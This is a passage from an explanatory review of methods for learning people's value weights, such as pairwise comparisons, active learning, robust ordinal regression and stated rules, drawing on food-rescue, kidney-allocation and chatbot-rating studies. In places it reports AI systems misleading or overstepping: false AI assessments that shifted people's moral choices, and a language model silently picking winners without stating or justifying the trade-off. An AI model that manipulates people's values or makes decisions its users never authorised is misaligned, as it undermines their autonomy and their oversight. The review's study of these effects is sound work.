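| The weight on one feature depends on another | Better if there are few such interactions |
| The person uses features that the program lacks | The advantage shrinks as more features are missing |

The program that looked for ties was less robust to noisy answers, and it lost its advantage when the noise was large. Both programs can perform poorly after a person changes their view because they chose their earlier questions to estimate weights that the person no longer uses.

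At one noise level the researchers tested, the Bayesian program overtook random questions after as few as 20 comparisons. By a rough calculation, that much noise would reverse about 12% of answers if there were five features. People departed from their usual answer about that often on the controversial kidney pairs. This is encouraging, but nobody knows whether their inconsistency comes from noisy answers or from varying weights, and the advantage of active learning depends on which it is. Repeating comparisons does not easily distinguish the two, since both make close calls less stable.

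The simulated people were also as likely to count a feature against an alternative as in its favour. Designers usually know in advance that greater poverty counts in a charity's favour and a longer drive counts against it. Some of the advantage may therefore come from learning the direction of each preference, which designers could build into a real program from the start.

### Easy questions and close calls

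A program that selects questions whose answers are uncertain can ask ones that nobody can answer reliably. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) describe a robot learning how fast to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second. To split that range in half, it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. The researchers prove that volume removal, a popular method for selecting such questions, gives its highest possible score to a question with two identical options, because no one can predict the answer.

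Their alternative subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the program knew the person's weights:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer once the weights are known

Suppose a program assigns equal probability to two sets of weights for a volunteer, either 6 for poverty and −2 for travel, or 2 and −6. One candidate pair differs by 3 percentage points of poverty and 3 minutes of driving, and another by 45 points and 45 minutes. For both pairs, the program would give even odds on her answer. But under either set of weights, the chance that she gives the answer her weights favor is 55% on the first pair and 95% on the second. The first question therefore yields 0.007 bits of information and the second 0.72, about 100 times as much. People who tried the robot system reported that questions chosen for the information they yield were easier.

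Active learning works best early on, when the program can't yet predict answers that the person finds easy. Once the program has a good estimate of the weights, it can predict most of those answers, and the informative questions left are mainly those where the options have large differences that nearly cancel out. These resemble the controversial kidney pairs, which people answered least consistently. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for some inconsistency on such pairs, so the answers remain useful if people are only choosing noisily. But if people settle close calls by a habit, such as always going by years of life, their answers will be misleading, and active learning will collect more of them than random questions would.

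A designer can limit the damage by choosing pairs with large differences without requiring a tie. Shen and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing pairs for reward models, which learn from people's preferences to score chatbot replies. Across two datasets and three language models, the two best and most stable methods took into account both how large the differences were and how uncertain the answer was. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) goes further by treating ambiguous comparisons as unreliable and constructing informative questions that people can answer with confidence. Flanigan and Si's simulations suggest that allowing "I cannot decide" as an answer would also help.

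### Ten questions about hospital policy

Few studies have compared active learning with random questions on real people making moral choices. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, analysed answers from 193 online workers who imagined helping a hospital ration intensive care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. The workers compared policies described by outcomes such as the life-years saved and the chance of survival in each age group. Each of the 25 policies had 16 features, including two measures of inequality between age groups that only the program saw.

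Each person answered ten questions chosen by the program and ten random ones, with half the group starting with each kind. Three unrelated puzzles separated the two sets. For each set, the program recommended the policy with the highest worst-case score across all the weights that fitted the answers, allowing for some inconsistency. It chose its own questions to raise that worst-case score as much as possible. Each person then chose between the two recommended policies. The survey took 6.5 minutes on average.

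Of the 155 people who preferred one recommendation, 94 (61%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 68%) chose the policy based on the program's questions, and 61 chose the one based on random questions. The other 38 were indifferent, in some cases because both sets of questions had led to the same policy.

Ten answers are far too few to determine 16 weights, but the program only had to pick one policy out of 25. The experiment does not show that the recommended policy was anyone's favourite, or how many random questions would have worked as well as the ten chosen ones. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) reports similar evidence from robotics. In its user study, questions chosen for information gain were 1.95 times as likely as random ones to lead to the better-rated robot behaviour, though the difference was only borderline significant.

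### Borrowing answers from other people

If a designer wants only a group's weights, each person can answer fewer questions. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, described patients by age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and health (either no other major problems or skin cancer in remission), which makes eight profiles and 28 pairs. Each of 289 people judged all 28 pairs, in an average of seven minutes. Asking about every pair is practical only with so few profiles, because four features with three values each would make 81 profiles and 3,240 pairs.

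The researchers fitted one Bradley–Terry model to all 8,092 answers. If each person had answered only ten questions, the standard errors would have been about 1.7 times as large, but this may not have mattered. In a simulated kidney exchange, the researchers used the scores only to choose between plans with equally many transplants. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order barely changed who got a kidney. For this use, comparisons beyond those needed to establish the order would therefore have added little.

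A system that gives each stakeholder a vote needs a model of each person, but it can still borrow from the group by combining the two sources:

combined weight = (I × own weight + G × group average) / (I + G)

Here I is the information in the person's own answers, and G is 1 divided by the variance of the weight across people. Suppose the volunteers' poverty weights average 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that G is 4. If each answer adds 0.0625 units of information, the group average carries as much information as 64 of a volunteer's own answers. If the standard deviation were 2, it would carry as much as four.

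Using other people's answers reduces the number of comparisons needed, but it can misrepresent people with unusual views. Suppose a volunteer's travel weight is −2 and her 50 answers give a poverty weight of 1, so travel matters more to her. If I is 3.125 and G is 4, the combined poverty weight is 2.1, and the model ranks poverty first. Her vote would then support the majority on the issue where she disagrees with it. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* mentions a less risky way to use other people's answers, which is to ask new participants the questions that revealed a lot about earlier ones. A new participant's weights could then still come only from her own answers.

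### How long does a stated model take?

In the 412 Food Rescue study, writing a scoring sheet took about an hour, and so did answering 40 to 50 comparisons while thinking aloud. Comparisons can go much faster when people work alone. Freedman and colleagues' participants averaged 15 seconds per comparison. At that rate, 50 comparisons would take about 13 minutes and 200 would take 50 minutes. But the patients they compared differed on only three features, and nobody asked them to explain their choices. To determine which method is faster, a study would have to time both under the same conditions.

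The time needed to build a stated model depends more on the number of features than on the desired precision. Swing weighting with seven features takes one ranking and six ratings, after someone explains the ranges. Asking for the weights again and averaging them would reduce random variation, but it wouldn't correct a person who consistently misjudges how much a feature matters to her. More comparisons cannot correct a bias in how she chooses either, but they can reduce sampling error, which made even a perfectly consistent simulated person's models differ between sessions.

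### When to stop

The simplest rule is to fix the number of questions in advance. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) bases that number on how much time clinicians have. Bıyık and colleagues instead assign each question a penalty, such as the time it takes, and stop when no remaining question would provide enough information to outweigh its penalty. In the one-weight example, the 51st answer reduces the standard error by 0.006, about eight times as much as the 201st. The designer still has to decide how much information justifies another 15 seconds of a volunteer's time.

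A learning curve measures the benefit in correct predictions. Before the main survey, a designer could run a pilot in four steps:

1. Ask 50 people 80 random comparisons each, and set aside 20 of each person's answers for testing.
2. Fit each person's model to 10 of the remaining answers, then to 20, 30 and so on up to 60, repeating this with different random selections.
3. Plot the average accuracy on the test answers against the number of answers used.
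4. Choose the point after which ten more answers would add less than, say, one percentage point.

The pilot needs a group because 20 test answers from one person are too few. If a model's true accuracy is 85%, its score on 20 answers has a standard error of eight percentage points, which would hide any gain from another ten comparisons. With 1,000 test answers from 50 people, the standard error is about one point. The test pairs should be random even if the main survey uses active learning, because the pairs active learning selects are unusually difficult or extreme. The designer can then draw a second curve for the questions selected by active learning and see whether it rises faster.

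Repeating a few comparisons during the pilot gives an estimate of the highest accuracy any model could reach. If the model's accuracy levels off at 78% while people give their usual answer 93% of the time, more questions of the same kind will not close the gap. The model probably lacks a feature or has the wrong form, and the designer would learn more by asking participants to explain the answers the model predicted incorrectly.

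## Do participants' views change while they are being asked?

Asking people to explain their answers, or just asking them many questions, can change the views that the designer is trying to record. Such a change lasts, unlike the random variation that makes people contradict themselves on close calls.

Suppose a volunteer compares the same two charities at the start and end of a session, and again a month later. At the start, she has a 30% chance of choosing the charity in the poorer area. If her view doesn't change, the chance stays at 30%, and any two of her answers will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The session might instead raise the chance to 80%, either permanently or temporarily.

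| Chance of choosing the poorer area (start, end, a month later) | Start and end differ | End and later differ | Start and later differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation: 30%, 30%, 30% | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| Lasting change: 30%, 80%, 80% | 62% | 32% | 62% |
| Passing influence: 30%, 80%, 30% | 62% | 62% | 42% |

Answers from one session cannot distinguish a lasting change from a passing influence.

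In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues looked for lasting change in the kidney choices of 404 people. They fitted a model to each person's answers from each session. Two models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart, as one would expect if views drift. But the correlation was only −0.12, so the time gap explained little of the variation in agreement. The researchers also report that the 153 least stable people kept changing the importance they gave to different features. But their measure adds up the changes from one session to the next, so it can only rise, and sampling error alone would raise it.

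A clearer trend appeared among the 196 people with more stable answers, who tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people may have tired and looked only at what mattered most to them, or may have worked out what they thought.

### Preferences built during questioning

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviewed experiments suggesting that people often form their preferences while answering, instead of reporting ones they already had. In one experiment, gamblers at a Las Vegas casino considered two bets. The first offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average, and people chose each about equally often. Yet when they named the lowest price at which they would sell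 each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the first put a higher price on the second.

Slovic attributes such reversals to the way that naming a price in money draws attention to the amounts one could win. When researchers replaced the money with prizes such as cinema passes and dinners, the reversals fell from 41% to 24%. A food service volunteer with no settled view about poverty and distance might likewise form one based on whatever the question emphasizes. Simon et al. (2008) cite earlier researchers who saw preferences as more like something built than something dug up.

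People in the casino experiment might have had a preference beforehand that the pricing question distorted, so the result does not prove that they had none. Slovic also cites market experiments in which the reversals disappeared after repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Surveys about food or kidneys have no such penalties, but a designer can show people where their answers conflict.

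### Adjusting rules and cases to each other

A person who resolves such conflicts well reaches what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which their principles and judgements about cases fit together because they have revised each in light of the other. Suppose a volunteer believes that the poorest area should always come first, but is reluctant to drive 55 minutes to reach an area only one percentage point poorer than a nearby one. Neither her rule nor her reaction to the case automatically takes priority, so she can add an exception for small differences in poverty or decide that her reluctance was only about her own convenience.

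Lee and colleagues designed the food study with this process in mind. They intended people to encounter varied situations in the first comparisons, state their emerging policy by writing rules, and then test it on new comparisons.

Constructed preference, a theory about how people arrive at their answers, is compatible with reflective equilibrium, a standard for deciding which answers to keep. A volunteer could construct her view during the session and still hold it for good reasons.

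### What changed at 412 Food Rescue

Some participants in the food study felt they were applying their own rules inconsistently, especially in the first few comparisons. V1, for example, sometimes favoured smaller organisations and sometimes larger ones, then decided while writing the scoring sheet that size should not count.

V1 seems to have settled an open question more than reversed a view. If V1 had favoured large and small organisations about equally often, a linear model of the early answers would also have given size a weight near zero. The rule would then have made V1's answers more consistent without much changing the fitted weight. The study did not repeat the questions months later, so nobody knows whether the decision lasted.

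F3's priorities changed with the task. She stressed travel time in the comparisons and equity in her scoring sheet, then chose the model learned from her comparisons over the scoring sheet.

Her colleague F2 reconsidered for another reason. She had assumed that volunteers cared a lot about short drives, but their models varied, and some gave recipients' needs just as much weight as short drives. She wondered whether she had mostly heard from the people who complained. F2 was questioning a belief about other people, though this could change the weight she gives to travel time.

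Lee and colleagues suggest that writing rules led people to think more abstractly, or at a "higher level of construal" in psychologists' terms, while comparisons kept them thinking about real organisations. This fits what F3, V1 and R3 said about the two tasks.

But these are a few people's descriptions of their own thinking, and the researchers did not set out to test the idea. Everyone also made comparisons before writing rules, so practice could explain some of the difference. The scoring sheet may also have encouraged equity because three of its seven main features (food access, income and poverty) concerned need in the recipient's neighbourhood, and only one concerned travel. Someone who spread points evenly would give need three times as much weight as travel without thinking abstractly. And F3's two models differed little in practice, predicting 46 and 43 of her 50 test answers.

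### Random feedback about a person's values

Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether people's choices between kidney patients would follow a false description of their values. In every comparison, one patient had a longer life expectancy and the other had more dependents.

In the first experiment, 91 people judged ten pairs and then read that, according to an AI model, they cared a lot about either life expectancy or dependents. The researchers had picked the statement at random. When the participants judged the same ten pairs again in a new order, their choices showed no sign of moving towards the statement.

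In the second and third experiments, which had 322 and 369 participants, the researchers gave the assessment before any comparisons. Participants first rated the importance of other features, so that the assessment would seem to have a basis. They then read that they cared more about one of the two target features than the other, and judged 20 pairs. The table shows the average share of choices that favoured life expectancy.

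| What participants read | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No assessment | 45% | 40% |
| AI: you favour life expectancy | 56% | 45% |
| AI: the same, then "do you agree?" | 56% | not tested |
| Psychologists: you favour life expectancy | not tested | 60% |
| AI: you favour dependents | 40% | 42% |
| AI: the same, then "do you agree?" | 49% | not tested |
| Psychologists: you favour dependents | not tested | 42% |

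The life expectancy assessment from "expert psychologists" had an effect of 20 percentage points, the only one clearly beyond chance. The AI version raised the share by 11 points in one experiment and 5 in the other (one-sided p ≈ 0.06 and 0.15). The groups that received no assessment also differed by 5 points between the two experiments, so a gap of that size can easily arise without one. Telling people that they favoured dependents had no detectable effect.

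People may be easier to influence before they have made any choices, but Chan and colleagues cannot attribute the difference to timing alone because they also changed the pairs and the wording of the assessment after the first experiment.

The groups asked whether they agreed with a description of their preferences provide some evidence that many participants had a leaning before the first comparison. Among those told that they favoured life expectancy, people who agreed went on to favour it in 69% of their choices, compared with 19% for people who disagreed. Among those told that they favoured dependents, people who agreed favoured life expectancy in 34% of their choices, compared with 81% for people who disagreed. However, stating a leaning may have made participants stick to it.

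A learned model might be more persuasive than a random statement because it is based on the person's own answers. Chan and colleagues cite research on political attitudes in which people received false reports of positions they had taken. Some shifted towards those positions, and the change lasted longer if they had explained the position they supposedly held. A volunteer who explains why her model favours large charities could come to favour them herself, even if the model does so only because of a fitting error.

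An AI's verdicts can also be more influential when it gives reasons for them. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, 165 people were shown moral dilemmas along with answers that contradicted widely accepted norms. An AI model that explained its answers influenced participants about as much as a human majority did.

### The order of the cases

A designer can also influence participants' answers through the order of the questions. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) presented professional philosophers and two comparison groups with moral scenarios in different orders, including two versions of the trolley problem. In one version, a person can save several people by switching a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill someone else. In the other, the person has to push someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path to save them. Participants more often judged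 the two acts morally equivalent when they saw the footbridge version first, and the order affected philosophers about as much as it affected the other groups.

The order of the cases also affected which general principles people endorsed afterwards. As Schwitzgebel and Cushman later described the results, philosophers' support shifted for two of the three principles tested, and other people's shifted only for the third. This is a difficulty for reflective equilibrium, because if order influences both verdicts and principles, a person can bring the two into agreement and still hold a view that depends on which case came first.

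More reflection may not remove the effect of order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider different versions of a scenario. Order influenced these participants as much as it influenced the others. Nobody has shown that comparisons between charities produce order effects this large, but randomising the order for each participant takes little effort and prevents one order from pushing a whole group the same way. Each participant's answers may still depend on the order they saw.

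### Which answers should count?

If a volunteer's answers change during questioning, the designer has to decide which ones to use. Pooling them all makes sense when the variation is random, but not when she has changed her mind. Suppose her travel weight is −2 throughout, while her poverty weight rises from 1 in the early answers to 3 in the later ones. Averaging gives a poverty weight of 2, so the model treats poverty and travel as equally important, even though she put travel first at the beginning and poverty first at the end.

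The designer has had less opportunity to influence early answers, but these come from people who are still learning the task. In pilot tests, Chan and colleagues found that participants decided much faster after about three pairs. The researchers took this as a sign that people needed that many to grasp the task.

Later answers reflect what the person has learned, and some programs give them more weight for this reason. They may also reflect fatigue. The same pilot tests suggested that online participants would stay attentive for 20 to 30 pairs, fewer than many studies ask. For Keswani and colleagues, which answers a designer should prefer therefore depends on why the person's answers changed. If people use fewer features because they are tired, the designer should prefer the answers from when they considered everything. If they have simplified their view after thinking about it, the later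 answers are the better guide. The designer cannot tell which of these happened from the choices alone.

A designer could instead keep the answers that the person can defend, whether she gave them early or late. This would let V1 discard the early choices about size without treating every later choice as an improvement. But research on false feedback suggests that people can find reasons for views they acquired by accident. A fluent speaker can also defend a bad answer better than a hesitant speaker can defend a good one. Asking for a defence is more useful if the person sees both of her conflicting answers without knowing which came first.

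### Learning or influence?

One reason to treat these changes as learning is that few people have ever had to weigh a charity's poverty rate against the length of a volunteer's drive, so their first answers may be guesses. They notice consequences they had not considered when they compare options, and contradictions in their views when they write rules. Four of the 20 people interviewed about kidney allocation changed their opinions during the conversation, which Keswani and colleagues interpret as part of a learning process. On this view, a designer who used only first answers would model opinions that some participants no longer hold.

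The designer chooses almost everything that people learn from, including the features, the examples, the order of the tasks and the graphs of the results. The designer also benefits from an accurate model, and people become easier to predict when they begin to apply a simple rule. A procedure that pushes people towards simple rules will therefore produce more accurate models whether or not their views have improved.

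It matters a great deal whether the cause of a change in someone's view also gives them a reason for it. Learning that volunteers mind long drives less than she thought gives F2 a reason to reconsider travel time. A randomly chosen sentence attributed to imaginary psychologists gives a kidney participant no reason to care more about life expectancy. F3's scoring sheet is an intermediate case, because it may have reminded her of values she holds or merely listed more features about need. She could be told about both possibilities and asked which model she still prefers, but people can't always detect such influences on themselves.

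### A study that could tell them apart

Randomly assigning people to start with comparisons or with rules, as in the fairer test of endorsement, could also help separate learning from influence. Participants would judge the same 20 pairs at the start, at the end and a month later, mixed with other questions to make them hard to recognise. A third group would only make comparisons, to show the effects of practice and fatigue without rule writing. Some people in each group would skip the opening pairs, to test whether judging those pairs in itself affects later answers.

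The study would have to be much larger than the one at 412 Food Rescue. If people vary as much as they did in Chan and colleagues' second experiment, it would need about 200 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between them. Adjusting for each person's opening answers could halve that number if those answers correlate at about 0.7 with the final ones.

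If people's views changed in the same direction whichever task came first, and the change lasted a month, learning would be the more plausible explanation. It would not be certain, because both groups would have seen the same list of features, and a slanted list could push everyone in one direction. The researchers could check this by giving some people a list with fewer features about need. If the groups differed at the end of the session but not a month later, the order of the tasks would have had only a temporary effect, and a designer could avoid it by waiting before building the final model.

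The hardest result to interpret would be a lasting difference between the groups, with people in both defending their views. Each person might have reached a reflective equilibrium, but the designer's choice of which task came first would have helped determine which equilibrium they reached.

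## How can the two methods be combined?

A designer can use comparisons and stated rules to correct each other. A person can go back and forth between cases and rules, or state weights as a starting point for a learned model. Comparisons can also narrow a range of acceptable weights, and a list of the person's priorities can guide how the program interprets their choices.

### Alternating between cases and rules

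The participants at 412 Food Rescue made comparisons, wrote a scoring sheet and then made more comparisons. A designer could turn this sequence into a loop:

1. The person answers some comparisons and then writes rules.
2. A program applies the rules to the earlier pairs and to thousands of new ones.
3. It finds pairs on which the rules contradict the person's answers, or the model fitted to them.
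4. The person looks at these pairs and changes the rule, the answer or neither.

Suppose a volunteer sends a donation to recipient B, 45 minutes away, and then writes the rule "never drive more than 40 minutes". When she sees the conflict, she might raise the limit to 50 minutes, decide that her choice was a mistake, or allow longer drives to very poor areas. If her rules and the learned model disagree on 5% of random pairs, 40 random comparisons would include only about two disagreements. A program can instead search for pairs on which they disagree and show her only those.

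*Botender* (2025) presents a system that generates cases like these for online communities designing their own chatbots. In its background section, the paper links the approach to reflective equilibrium and notes that cases that conflict with a principle or divide the group are often the most useful for refining it.

The food study cannot show whether alternating produces better models, because all participants followed the same sequence. Agreement between rules and answers at the end of the loop is also weak evidence, because the loop is designed to produce it. The designer needs test pairs that the person has not used to revise anything.

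### Statements as a starting point

People can often say whether a feature counts for or against an alternative, even if they cannot say by how much. With seven features, there are 128 combinations of these positive and negative signs and 5,040 orders of importance. Someone who states both the signs and the order narrows 645,120 possible combinations of the two to one before making any comparisons.

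If the program treats these statements as fixed, however, no number of answers can correct a mistake. Some food study participants favoured medium-sized organisations, so either sign for size would have been wrong. A more forgiving method adds a penalty for moving away from the stated weights. The program then minimises

−ℓ(β) + (μ/2) Σ(βᵢ − sᵢ)²

where ℓ(β) is the log-likelihood of the answers, sᵢ is the stated weight on feature i, and μ sets how much the designer trusts the statement. With one unknown weight, the program in effect averages the stated weight with the weight from the choices, as it did earlier with the group average, and μ is the amount of information that the statement counts for. Take a volunteer with a travel weight of −2 who says that poverty counts twice as much as travel, although her choices imply that it counts 0.9 times as much. Her stated poverty weight is 4 and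 her choices point to 1.8. If each answer adds 0.0625 units of information and μ is 1, her statement is worth 16 answers.

| Answers | Combined poverty weight | Poverty relative to travel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 times |
| 50 | 2.3 | 1.2 times |
| 200 | 2.0 | 0.98 times |

The stakeholder's statement affects the average most when she has answered few comparisons. This is reasonable if the statement roughly describes the same weights that guide her choices. If she judges differently when stating than when choosing, as in the road safety experiment, the average may represent neither judgement.

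Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, use a similar formula but collect the statements during the comparisons. A language model first lists reasons for choosing either side of many example cases, then condenses them into about ten dimensions, such as privacy in moral dilemmas. After each choice, participants see what the program would infer from it, for instance that they like actions that keep things private, and can confirm, remove or change each inference. The program averages these responses into stated weights, then rescales those weights to match the size of the weights inferred from the choices, because saying how important something is doesn't show how consistently someone chooses.

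In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, limiting the model to these dimensions improved its predictions of held-out choices, and participants' edits could improve them further. Participants also preferred the resulting profiles in direct comparisons. But participants were reacting to the program's suggestions, so their edits show what they will accept or correct, which may differ from what they would have said unprompted.

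Poor statements, such as the importance ratings in the camera study, are a less useful starting point.

### Keeping every weight that fits

A program can also keep all the weights that fit a person's answers and decide only the cases where all those weights give the same result. This method, robust ordinal regression, comes from Greco et al. (2008). *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (2012) defines a scoring function as compatible if it reproduces the person's answers. One alternative is necessarily preferred to another if it scores at least as well under every compatible function, and possibly preferred if it does so under at least one.

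To apply this to the food example, we can replace travel time with closeness, which is 1 for no travel and 0 for 60 minutes, so that both features count in a charity's favour. If the two weights sum to 1, the only unknown is the poverty weight, w.

| Charity | Travel time | Poverty rate | Closeness | Poverty, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 minutes | 12% | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| B | 45 minutes | 48% | 0.25 | 0.80 |
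| C | None | 6% | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| D | 48 minutes | 36% | 0.20 | 0.60 |

If the volunteer chooses B over A, then

0.80w + 0.25(1 − w) > 0.20w + 0.75(1 − w)

which simplifies to 1.1w > 0.5, so w is above 0.455. If she chooses C over D, then

0.10w + 1.00(1 − w) > 0.60w + 0.20(1 − w)

which simplifies to 1.3w < 0.8, so w is below 0.615. For any new pair, the program only has to check the two ends of this range, because the difference between two scores changes in a straight line as w changes.

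| The poorer charity is | Its lead at w = 0.455 | Its lead at w = 0.615 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points poorer, 15 minutes farther | 0.09 | 0.21 | Poorer charity |
| 15 points poorer, 45 minutes farther | −0.30 | −0.13 | Nearer charity |
| 30 points poorer, 30 minutes farther | −0.05 | 0.12 | Undecided |

If both features vary evenly and independently, half of all random pairs are undecided before the volunteer answers anything. The first answer reduces this to about 28% and the second to about 10%.

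The volunteer's answers do not favor either charity in the table's undecided pair. The program could still send the food to the poorer one by using the middle of the range, 0.535, but it would be better to ask her about the pair, since her answer would also narrow the range to one side of 0.5. If she is unavailable, the program can refer the case to a dispatcher or use a tie-break she has approved, such as a lottery, and record that the tie-break decided it. In a system where models vote, her model could abstain.

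In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) define "silent value completion" as picking a winner without stating the extra assumption this requires. They gave the language model GPT-6.1-sol pairs of texts in which each text was better on some criteria, without saying how to trade the criteria off. The model picked a winner in 176 of 400 trials, and in 119 of these it gave no reason for favouring one text's advantages over the other's. A designer who lets a language model apply someone's written priorities could therefore get decisions that the person never authorised.

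### When the answers contradict each other

Suppose the volunteer also prefers a charity 48 minutes away with 30% poverty to one 6 minutes away with 12%. This choice requires w to be above 0.7, but her choice of C over D requires it to be below 0.615. Her choice of B over A is compatible with either requirement, so the program can show her only the two conflicting choices and ask whether she wants to change one.

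She may want to keep both. They would make sense under the rule "poorest first, unless a charity is next door", which no pair of fixed weights can represent. The conflict could also be noise, since someone who follows a Bradley–Terry model with weights of 3 and −2 would give these three answers about 14% of the time.

If the program must still produce weights, it can choose those that deviate least from her answers, as *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) also does. The chosen weights depend on how the program measures deviation. A poverty weight of 0.652 minimises the largest deviation, missing each of the two conflicting answers by about 0.05 points. A weight of 0.615 minimises the total deviation by respecting her choice between C and D and overruling the other answer. She should know which answer the program has overruled.

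The full method, described in *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (2015), allows any rising curve for each feature, not just the straight line used in this example. This can accommodate thresholds, but more functions then fit the same answers, so more pairs stay undecided.

### A test with 80 evaluators

Pan and colleagues tested the method on existing records from 80 people who had compared chatbot replies. These people had judged which reply was more helpful, more truthful and more harmless, and which was better overall. At first, the program chose a reply only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. It then used up to four of each person's earlier answers about pairs in which each reply was better on a different criterion, to narrow the range of weights that person might give the criteria.

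This took 180 answers. For two evaluators, no weights fitted the answers, so the program went back to the starting rule. Across 4,847 later comparisons, the narrower weights decided 110 more cases, or 2.27% of the total. The table shows how the result depended on the number of answers used. The last column excludes cases where the evaluator had no overall preference.

| Maximum answers per evaluator | Evaluators with contradictory answers | Additional decisions | Additional decisions that were wrong |
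|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 62 | 5 of 61 (8%) |
| 2 | 1 | 92 | 12 of 89 (13%) |
| 4 | 2 | 110 | 16 of 106 (15%) |
| 8 | 4 | 98 | 16 of 95 (17%) |

The error rate under the starting rule was only 0.7%, but the cases it covered were easy ones in which one reply had no disadvantage. An error rate of 15% on conflicting cases is much better than guessing, and some of the errors may come from evaluators who would have changed their answers. Still, "necessarily preferred" means only that the conclusion follows if the answers are reliable and the person uses a weighted sum.

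Using up to eight answers produced fewer decisions than using up to four. If an evaluator's answers are consistent, more answers can only narrow the set of possible weights, which never removes a decision. The drop must therefore come from evaluators whose answers became contradictory. A program that discards all of an evaluator's answers because of one contradiction wastes information that a Bradley–Terry model would use.

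The evaluators did not see or approve their ranges of weights, and the test had only three criteria, for which the evaluators provided their own scores. In a separate analysis, replacing an evaluator's own scores with the average of other people's raised the error rate from 0.6% to 28.8% on the same 2,707 comparisons. Whose scores are used matters less for travel time, which a service can measure, than for a feature such as need, which people may assess differently.

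People could also state the range directly. In another dataset, with four criteria, Pan and colleagues limited every weight to between 0.20 and 0.40. The share of comparisons decided rose from 78.0% to 80.5%, and 3.9% of the additional decisions were wrong. The researchers chose these limits, so the result does not show whether stakeholders could set useful ones.

### Asking for priorities before interpreting choices

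Even precise weights on individual features cannot represent a wish about how all the donations are divided. Flanigan and Si propose priority-aware learning, which starts with the person describing their priorities for how the decision rule should behave. The designer turns each priority into a formula that scores complete rules. For each comparison, the program calculates how strongly each priority supports each option. The person's answer, even if it is "I cannot decide", then limits the possible weights on the priorities.

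Suppose ten donations will go to A or B, and a stakeholder wants six to go to A. She also wants short drives, and B is closer. Each priority gets a score from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. If she averages over all the ways the other nine could go, sending one donation to A instead of B raises the split score by 0.082 and lowers the drive score by 0.1. She therefore chooses A only if the split has more than about 55% of the total weight.

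An ordinary learned model that sees her choose A every time would send all ten donations there. The priority-aware program knows about the 6–4 split, and at any weight above 55% it recommends exactly that. The difference is large, because 10–0 is worse than 6–4 for both of her priorities:

| Donations to A and B | Split score | Drive score |
|---|---|---|
| 6–4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 10–0 | 0.33 | 0 |

A stakeholder's wish for an even split would still not show up in single comparisons, so she would have to state how much weight she gives it or compare whole outcomes.

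Flanigan and Si have not tested the procedure with people. Their simulations gave the program the right features in advance, so they skipped the hardest steps, which are getting people to name their priorities and turning their words into formulas. For a vague wish such as "a fair share", they suggest that the program keep more than one translation and ask a follow-up question when the difference would affect a decision. The calculations could also become difficult when there are many possible rules, though the program could estimate the results from a sample.

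*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that people's reasons help in interpreting their choices. It analyses a survey in which 1,376 people divided 100 points among six energy policies for a Dutch municipality, and 876 of them explained at least one choice. Someone might, for example, support a policy associated with sustainability but mention only its cost. When choices and reasons conflicted like this, the methods that gave priority to the reasons produced estimates of people's values that were closer to those of human evaluators.

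However, these evaluators were judging other people's values, so the result does not show that participants would have endorsed the estimates. The researchers also tried checking the interpretation of reasons first for the participants whose choices and reasons differed most, but this did not clearly work better than standard ways of selecting whom to check. The values were labels such as "cost-effectiveness", which are much simpler than formulas for whole decision rules.

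### Interviews by language models

Language models can ask for priorities and reasons in ordinary conversation. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-4 and 388 online participants. Some answered open questions, yes-or-no questions or questions about edge cases that GPT-4 had invented. Others wrote a paragraph about their preferences or, for one topic, labelled examples. After five minutes, GPT-4 used each participant's responses to predict their answers to new cases.

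The topics were which articles people wanted to read, which email addresses a website should accept, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. The interviews led to better predictions than the paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, and participants found them no more mentally demanding. But on the moral question, the advantage was not statistically significant, with only 20 to 30 people in each group. No participants answered pairwise comparisons, so the study does not show whether interviews would do better.

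*LILO* (2025) comes closer to that comparison, using test problems with a known utility function. One message in ordinary language could be more useful than 8 to 16 pairwise comparisons, mainly at the start. According to the paper, the effort required by the two methods is hard to compare. At 15 seconds each, 16 comparisons take four minutes, so a carefully written message might save little time.

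Later studies with real people suggest that a longer conversation does not necessarily produce a better model. For *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas, most with three to five options, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers.

| Information used for the prediction | Accuracy |
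|---|---|
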